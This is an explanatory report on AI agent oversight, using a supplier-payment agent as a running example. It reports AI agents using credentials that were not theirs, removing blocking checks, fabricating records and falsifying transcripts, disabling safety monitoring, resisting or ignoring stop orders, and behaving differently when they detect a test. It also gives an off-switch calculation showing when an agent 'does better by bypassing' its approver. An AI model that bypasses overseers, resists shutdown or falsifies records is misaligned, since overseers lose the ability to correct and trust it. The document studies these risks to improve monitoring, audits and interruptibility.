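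Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike, even when the models come from different developers. A company that buys its agent from one developer and its monitor from another may therefore get less protection than it expects. But the experiments used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old, and did not involve monitoring agents. They also don't establish that similarity causes the favourable scores. The results are a good reason to doubt that different models' errors are independent, but an operator can't use them to estimate how many cases two particular monitors would both miss.

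When failures are rare, testing is a poor way to find out whether two programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed together once in ten million hours, that would be a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, yet a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A second monitor is still worth having, and Littlewood and Strigini report that diverse programs improve on single ones. But the paying company would probably gain more from a check with different weaknesses, such as comparing the account number with one the supplier confirmed by phone.

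### New releases and recognised tests

A record from one period helps predict the next only if conditions stay similar. OpenAI reported no top-severity alerts in March 2026, but that record had little bearing on the July breach, which involved a different model in an unmonitored evaluation. Also in July, OpenAI reported that its long-running model had failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured.

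Tests have an additional weakness if the agent can recognise them. An agent that behaves well whenever it detects a test will produce a clean record however many tests are run. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness, and OpenAI discussed it in a December 2026 account of how it measures alignment. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at noticing tests. Inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal a test, even if the rest of it comes from real conversations.

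An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models it examined respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The obvious worry is the reverse, that models behave better in tests than in real use. The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84 percent of the test runs, compared with 5 to 24 percent of the real cases.

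The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. When a model correctly guessed that it was supposed to respect warnings, it succeeded 61 percent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, it succeeded only 23 percent of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly and that six models are a small sample. Still, the result means that a developer can't correct a test score by assuming that the model behaved better than it would in real use, because it may have behaved worse.

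OpenAI describes its three methods as complementary. Fixed tests let it compare models and notice when a new one is worse, although a model that reasons about how it will be graded can distort the score. Monitoring during training and internal use shows what models do in real work, but it does not cover or detect everything. In the third method, auditing agents use a large amount of computing power to search for failures. These agents found models using credentials that were not theirs, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such findings prove that a behaviour is possible, but, as the news agency RBC-Ukraine notes in its report on the post, they do not show how often it occurs in real use.

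### Claims that still hold

An overseer can use a random sample to set an upper limit on how much misconduct occurred in a period that has already ended. Suppose that after the year ends, the paying company draws 3,000 of the year's 100,000 payments at random and checks each against the bank's records and the supplier's account of events. If it finds no serious misconduct, it can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 100 of the year's payments involved any. The payments need not be independent of one another, because the randomness comes from the draw. Nor does it matter whether the agent can recognise a test, because it could not have known which payments the company would draw. The company must be sure, however, that its list of payments is complete and that its checks would expose the misconduct.

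One confirmed case refutes a claim that an agent never does something, and the number of confirmed cases is a minimum for how many times it happened. An operator can also compare two monitors fairly by giving them the same recorded trajectories, though the one that does better may not do better on other kinds of misconduct.

Forecasting next year's rate of bad payments is harder, even if the agent and its work stay much the same. To show that fewer than one payment in 100,000 is bad, the company would have to check 300,000 payments and find no bad ones. That would take three years of reviewing every payment without updating the agent, which is impractical. If a single bad payment would be ruinous, the company should have the gate block it.

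## What do human approval and outside audits add?

The payment gate blocks any payment above 5,000 euros unless an accountant has approved it, but it cannot guarantee that the accountant read the invoice first. An accountant who approves everything delays payments without making them safer. The protection depends on the accountant's attention, and researchers were studying how people lose that kind of attention decades before companies had AI agents.

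### Why people stop checking

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the work left to people once a machine controls a factory process or an aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable. They then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either.

Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

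Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. An accountant who matched invoices to orders for ten years may recognise a strange invoice more quickly than a successor who has only ever clicked "approve".

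If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, only whether the result looks acceptable. This is a strong objection to having people recheck the agent's arithmetic, but a weaker one when the approver knows something the agent does not, for example from having just phoned the supplier.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises their distinction between two related problems, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is a tendency to accept an automated system's output as correct, possibly because this takes the least mental effort. Complacency is monitoring the system so little that performance suffers. Both tend to increase when the workload is high and the consequences are serious, which is when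 an operator most wants a careful approver.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand. People who approve an AI agent's actions may therefore pay less attention as the agent becomes more reliable.

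### How people supervise coding agents

The most detailed field data come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of the requests and stopped paying close attention to what they approved, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later approval rate of 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections probably reflected taste rather than safety concerns, but they still suggest that people read a plan more carefully than they read a command late in a long series.

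Anthropic also tested attention directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

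Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so adding a person's approval to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the testers and the check had made their errors independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The testers seem mostly to have caught commands that were also easy for the check to catch.

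Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and an accountant who answers for the company's money might do better. Bainbridge's argument would predict the decline during a session, although paid testers may tire sooner than people working on their own projects.

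In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested the automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that replacing careful human approval with this check could be a step backwards, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

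People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the period from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for newer users.

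Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that users step in at the right moments. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). Another 17 percent came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Programmers can usually test code before they release it, which a company cannot do with a bank transfer.

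Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies build on its models and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of them. The estimate was 67 percent for actions in complex work, compared with 87 percent in the simplest tasks. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

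Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible. Requiring approval only for those would interrupt people far less often than requiring it for every action. Anthropic advises governments against requiring approval for every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would naturally prefer this approach, but its data give some support for it.

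### One reviewer and 400 payments a day

Suppose the paying company makes 100,000 payments a year, or 400 on each of 250 working days. A careful comparison of the invoice, the order and the bank details takes three minutes, and one person can do this for six hours a day. The number of reviewers the company needs is

400 × 3 / 360 ≈ 3.3

A single reviewer gets through 120 payments a day and leaves 280 waiting. By Friday evening, 1,400 valid invoices may be unpaid, in which case the company is failing in its duty to suppliers. To keep up, the reviewer could spend only 54 seconds on each payment. If the company required approval for every action, and each payment took 15 actions, the reviewer would have 3.6 seconds per action.

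Hiring four reviewers would clear the queue, but it would not keep them attentive. If 0.2 percent of payments break a rule, a reviewer who checks 120 a day sees a violation about once every four working days. The rest should be approved, and the reviewer soon learns to expect that.

The company could instead have a person review only the payments to recently changed bank accounts, which make up 2 percent of the total, or eight a day. The reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each, including a phone call to the supplier, and finish in two hours.

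Reviewers need relevant expertise as well as time. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank whose agents check new clients, someone has to decide whether a flagged decision was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. They also report that 71 percent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. The accountant could similarly process a few invoices each week without the agent. Bainbridge also warned that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training. A company that bought an agent to save on accountants might therefore have to spend some of the savings on training.

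### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after release and monitor its use.

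Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. They should also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

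After release, Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate the incident and, until it has informed the authorities, may not alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause.

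The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to The National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, because that is not among the listed uses. If the company used the same model to rank job applicants, the duties would apply to that system.

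It is also unclear how closely people must monitor an agent to satisfy Article 14. *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a European Commission forum, argues that oversight of agents has to work action by action, because a series of innocent-looking steps can cause harm. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. The post promotes a software tool and is not official guidance. It acknowledges that the Act prescribes no particular technical design.

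A commenter, Remy Wehrung, objected that the company should first explain why it gave one agent all three permissions. Henri Sirkkavaara replied that outsiders cannot check such an explanation without a record of what the agent then did. The two demands are complementary. Refusing a permission usually takes less work than reviewing its use, since an agent that cannot edit suppliers' bank details makes no edits to review. The record then covers the actions the company allows.

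### Does a duty of oversight give control?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

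Suppose a company tells its accountant to approve all 400 payments its AI agent makes each day, and one goes to a fraudster. The company can point to a human approval, and the accountant takes the blame for a decision made in 54 seconds. Without the approval step, the company would have had to defend letting the agent pay unsupervised.

One reply is that these are failures of design, and that operators can test and improve a design. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands was such a test, and measured a human approver's detection rate the way developers measure an automated monitor's. The paying company could plant a few false invoices each month, count how many its accountant stops, and see whether fewer requests or better information raise the number. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine that is often made to fail artificially, so the false invoices should be rare.

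Green's proposal is close to this reply. He wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and he wants the public to review both before the agency adopts the algorithm. It is harder to agree on what should follow from a bad result. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but sets no minimum detection rate, so a company could fail its own test and keep both the agent and the approver. If an accountant stopped only 14 percent of the planted invoices, the company should not count approval as a safeguard.

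### Records that an auditor can use

Auditors work after the event, so they have more time than approvers but depend on the records. To reconstruct how a bad payment happened, an auditor needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and permissions it had, what it read and which commands it sent. The record should also include the gate's decision and what the approver saw on the screen. Otherwise the auditor cannot tell a careless approval from a reasonable one based on false information.

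Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for recording the model, tools and data an agent used. The format would also need privacy rules on what companies log, who can read the logs and how long companies keep them. They consider it impractical for a bank to keep every reasoning step and tool call, partly because of the cost and partly because the data are held by several companies that do not share them. A company could keep full records of payments and changes to bank details, and much less detailed records of the agent's routine reading.

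The agent must not be able to write its own record. After the Hugging Face incident, Greenblatt found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. One protection against later changes is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint. Each new record rᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

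hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing an old record changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends chaining fingerprints this way because it reveals tampering without a trusted third party. This doesn't hold if one party controls the whole log, since it could change a record and recalculate everything after it. The company could prevent this by sending the latest fingerprint to its auditor every evening. Even then, the chain only protects records after they are written, so the auditor has to compare entries with the bank's own records to find any that were false from the beginning.

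An auditor also has to know which agent did what. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses agent identifiers, labels that show which agents are involved in an interaction and can carry information about them, such as who operates them. If the paying agent's transfers carried an identifier, the bank would know whom to call about a suspicious payment. The identifier would have to distinguish between copies of the same agent, and the bank would need a way to verify it, since a fraudster could otherwise copy it.

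In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic lacked such labels and could not reliably link separate requests from its business customers into one session, so it had to judge each action in isolation. It could estimate the risk of a single payment, but could not tell whether that payment was the fiftieth in a row to the same supplier.

Labels that agents choose for themselves can mislead investigators. In the Hugging Face incident, many messages contained the word "PHASEONE", which the investigators first thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only during their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

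### What outside reviewers could see

METR took part in three reviews in 2026, two of them with Redwood Research, that gave outsiders unusual access to AI developers. The terms of the reviews differed considerably.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Pilot inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16 February to 16 March | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July to 11 August |
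| Access | Four developers' best internal models, with raw chain of thought, and answers to questions | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| Publication | Full report, which no company could veto | Full report, from which OpenAI could redact non-public information | Broad summary of a 61-page private report |
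| Could reviewers reveal that they had left something important out? | Yes | Yes | Not independently |
| Repairs | Another assessment tentatively planned for late 2026 | Outside the scope | Not verified |

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI decided what the reviewers would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period examined as 7 to 13 July. According to Greenblatt, the scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for repairs. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They could describe in detail how the agents had cooperated, but these limits left them in a poor position to explain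 how training had produced this behaviour.

OpenAI had planned to give the investigators two days on its premises, but it invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits. They needed the credits to run AI agents, which did much of the reading because three people could not get through more than a thousand very long transcripts. The investigators describe those agents as "often-unreliable". An outside audit of this size therefore also depends on automated monitors.

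OpenAI also limited the evidence that readers could see. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version to protect its intellectual property. The investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. They were allowed to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not describe, and they wrote that it had not, except where the text noted otherwise. Readers cannot check that statement, so they can rely on it only if they trust the investigators.

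METR had more freedom to publish the Frontier Risk Report. The four developers could remove their own confidential information but had no right to approve the report. METR also allowed any company to leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether another company joined and then withdrew.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may have been reasonable, but they mean that a lack of criticism in the report is only weak evidence in a company's favour.

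The pilot inside OpenAI perhaps gave reviewers the deepest technical access but made the least detail public. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI received the full report and could redact the public summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

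The terms of outside audits have not improved steadily. The Frontier Risk Report appeared in May without company approval. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text before METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

The clearest gap is that nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the repairs it made after the pilot. A natural next step would be for the reviewers to return and repeat the original tests. This would probably cost less than the first visit because they would already know the system and what to look for.

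### Who chooses the auditor?

OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promises them access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Such access could address the biggest gap in the Hugging Face investigation. METR's own proposal for investigating incidents includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

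Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators objected to arrangements of this kind in an open letter, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses.

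The objection is serious because, if Accenture earns money when its clients use Claude, a finding that delays a new Claude model could cost Accenture sales. Financial auditing offers a precedent. US law lets companies pay the auditors who examine them, but since 2002 it has barred the auditors of listed companies from also selling those companies several kinds of consulting.

Even an unpaid evaluator is not fully independent, because it relies on the developer for access. METR takes no payment for these assessments and still softened some of its choices to keep its access. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, and it acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled. Developers, for their part, worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. A confidentiality agreement can address that without giving the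 developer control over the conclusions. For its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR let Anthropic review and edit the summary but kept final approval.

All these arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed an accord at the White House in which they committed to independent external auditors. The Associated Press reports that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. This accord is voluntary too, and no court can enforce it. Tom's Guide notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

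Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315, which includes a duty to undergo audits. A legal duty can prevent companies from dropping audits unnoticed, because a missing audit becomes a breach that a regulator can detect. It does less to ensure the quality of the audit unless the law also specifies who may choose the auditor, what the auditor may examine and who may edit the report. OpenAI's August terms would have satisfied a law that required only an outside report, even though they excluded the repairs.

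## Can an agent be stopped and corrected in time?

An operator who discovers misconduct can respond in several ways, from refusing a single action to retiring the agent. The table lists these corrections from mildest to most severe, with the agent that pays suppliers as the example.

| Correction | What changes | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an action | The gate blocks one payment and the agent carries on | There is nothing to undo, because no money has moved |
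| Pause a session | The agent stops partway, and a person can let it resume | Nothing the agent has already done |
| Withdraw permissions | The agent keeps working but can no longer edit bank details, for example | Nothing, though it prevents more acts of the same kind |
| Roll back | The operator restores an earlier version of the agent, or of the data it changed | Edits to the company's own records, but not bank transfers or sent emails |
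| Retrain | The developer changes how the model tends to behave | No past harm |
| Retire | The operator stops using the agent | No past harm, and the company also loses the agent's useful work |

Every correction except refusal comes after at least one bad action, and only a rollback repairs any of the damage. Rolling back a model also restores the earlier version's faults. OpenAI once withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, but the blog post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that the model seems to have kept harming some users after the rollback. Retirement is easiest before anyone depends on a model. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was reportedly more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

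Milder corrections, such as pausing the agent, suit weak evidence. A person can lift a pause within minutes if the alarm is false, so it is reasonable to let even a monitor with many false alarms trigger a pause. But pausing has risks too. If a pause interrupts the agent after it has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, the next session might pay the invoice again.

### The cost of a delay

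The harm done before a stop grows with the agent's speed and with the time people take to respond. In the September incident at OpenAI, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. Suppose the paying agent starts sending money to fraudsters at 20 payments a minute, and the company stops it after the same 18 minutes. By then the agent has made

20 × 18 = 360 payments

At up to 5,000 euros each, the 360 payments could cost the company 1.8 million euros. Halving the response time would still let through 180 payments, worth up to 900,000 euros.

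Now suppose that the gate also caps the running total of unapproved payments at 50,000 euros in any hour, slightly more than the company normally pays out. The agent could reach the cap in 30 seconds, with ten payments of 5,000 euros, and the gate would refuse the rest. For any delay of up to an hour,

loss ≤ the smaller of (speed × delay × largest payment) and the cap

The cap therefore protects the company far more than a faster alarm would. It doesn't help against slow fraud, such as one false invoice of 3,200 euros a day, which an alarm or an audit has to catch. Harms with no obvious unit, such as revealing a supplier's confidential price, are also hard to cap.

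OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule, announced in August, allows up to 30 minutes for the alert and then another 30 for the teams to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for an hour without anyone breaking the rule, long enough for the paying agent to make 1,200 payments.

The rule's best feature is that doubt leads to a pause, because a team that had to prove misconduct before intervening would often take much longer. For customers, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor works asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for its result. OpenAI still advises customers to require human approval for consequential actions.

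### Does an agent have a reason to accept a stop?

These calculations assume that the agent stops when told to. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined this argument with a simple model.

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. It aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know U. It can act immediately, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

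Suppose the paying agent thinks an invoice is valid with probability 0.6, in which case paying it is worth +10, and fraudulent with probability 0.4, in which case paying it is worth −10. Paying immediately is worth

E[U] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the agent defers to an accountant who is always right, the good payment goes through and the bad one does not, so deferring is worth

E[max(U, 0)] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

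The agent gains by deferring because it learns something about U from the accountant's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action might be either good or bad. This depends on the person having a reason for pressing the switch. If the agent regarded a press as random, it would learn nothing from it and gain nothing by deferring.

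If the accountant makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The same calculation for an agent that thinks the invoice is valid with probability p, where p is at least one half, shows that it should defer only while

e < 1 − p

So the agent has a reason to defer only if the accountant is less likely than the agent to be wrong. An agent that is 99 percent sure about an invoice would defer only to someone who is wrong in fewer than one in 100 decisions.

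This problem can arise in practice when approvers are inattentive, like those in the previous section. Suppose an accountant approves 97 percent of valid payments but stops only 14 percent of fraudulent ones. In the original example, deferring to this accountant is worth about 2.4, slightly more than acting alone. But if the agent is 99 percent sure the payment is valid, deferring is worth about 9.5 and acting alone 9.8, so the agent does better by bypassing the accountant.

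Bypassing a person is sometimes best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. However, an agent that wrongly believes it knows better than a competent adult will also conclude that it should bypass them.

Designers could make an agent less certain so that it defers more often, but this would make it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their model, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

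### Agents with the wrong goal

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an agent may be wrong about what people want in a way that no instruction can correct. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, but only the person knows which. One agent in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it values the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. Both 2 and 54 are more than 1, so this agent chooses the risky action even when ordered to stop.

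The error and the bad outcome coincide 5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person can expect a net loss no matter what instructions they give. An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it.

An override that stops the agent regardless of its calculations raises the expected value to 0.9. But the faulty agent may try to avoid situations in which the override works. Carey finds that rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't reliably prevent this. A large reward makes working agents shut down too, and if the reward only matches what the agent would have earned by continuing, even a small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the agent avoid it.

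These failures violate requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for "corrigible" systems, which accept correction. Such a system should shut down when told to and have no incentive to prevent or cause the order. Any agents it creates should also obey shutdown orders. By adjusting an agent's goals, Soares and colleagues could at best make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and shutting itself down.

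A defender of the off-switch game can reply that designers should give the agent accurate uncertainty, including about its own programming. Carey answers that designers would then have to foresee every important error, although people need a stop button precisely when the other safeguards have failed. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, that overrides the rest of the system, and that the agent has no incentive to remove. The payment gate can play this role if the company can close it by hand. Closing it would cut the agent off from the bank even if the agent's goal were wrong, as long as the agent can't alter the gate.

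Another objection comes from a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines. The theorem applies to agents that can influence whether someone presses their off button and that meet several consistency conditions, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

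The theorem alone doesn't establish that shutting agents down would be catastrophically difficult, because it assumes the agent can prevent people from pressing the shutdown button. A company can often remove that ability by keeping the button out of the agent's reach.

Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that agents tend to avoid shutdown under most possible goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that a result about most goals reveals little about how an agent with one particular goal will behave. This is a fair objection to the prediction that every agent will resist shutdown, but an operator still has to find out whether its own agent will.

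Developers may also be able to avoid the preference that leads an agent to resist being stopped. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty about goals with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Thornley's theorem implies that an agent with no preference between being stopped and continuing has no reason to interfere. Developers would still need a way to train such preferences reliably.

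### Learning from interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions even if it doesn't understand its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather it went out.

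Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour that isn't part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether it does can depend on the learning method. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimates the value of an action as

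reward now + γ × value of the best next action

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A related method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. If a person forces the robot to stop outside, Sarsa lowers its estimate of going outside. Q-learning doesn't, because carrying a box is still the best next action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a simple modification.

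The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, in a world with finitely many situations. Early in training, pressing the button must sometimes have no effect, so that the agent can explore enough. The reward must also be correct, so the result doesn't answer Carey's objection. The guarantee can fail when several agents learn at once and each learns independently. El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can hold again if the agents detect interruptions and leave the affected observations out of their learning.

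No company can meet the first condition with real money, but the basic lesson still applies. If an accountant pauses the payment agent whenever it asks about an unusual invoice, and the developer counts paused sessions as failures when retraining it, the agent could learn to stop asking about unusual invoices.

### How often current agents stop

Current agents usually stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the average failure rate ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 percent, depending on the set of tasks.

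The rates varied widely between models, and for some models they rose sharply without the signature check. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised stop requests in files and query results that the agents read. The correct response to these was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped by a hidden request, without it |
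|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop commands were unsigned, the models most likely to obey a genuine one also tended to be the most likely to obey a fake one. If the paying agent obeyed any message telling it to stop, a fraudster could halt the company's payments by putting such a message in an invoice.

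Signing a stop order doesn't ensure that the agent stops, however. In tests based on real programming sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models kept working to finish their task. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because the budget was almost exhausted, it rushed to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

These figures probably include some harmless failures. In nearly a fifth of the failures that Biyani and colleagues classified in the programming sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. A model's stated reason may also differ from its real one. In the tests without signatures, 77 percent of failures involved the agent carrying on without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator should therefore check that the activity has stopped, and close the gate if it hasn't.

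### Pauses and repairs in 2026

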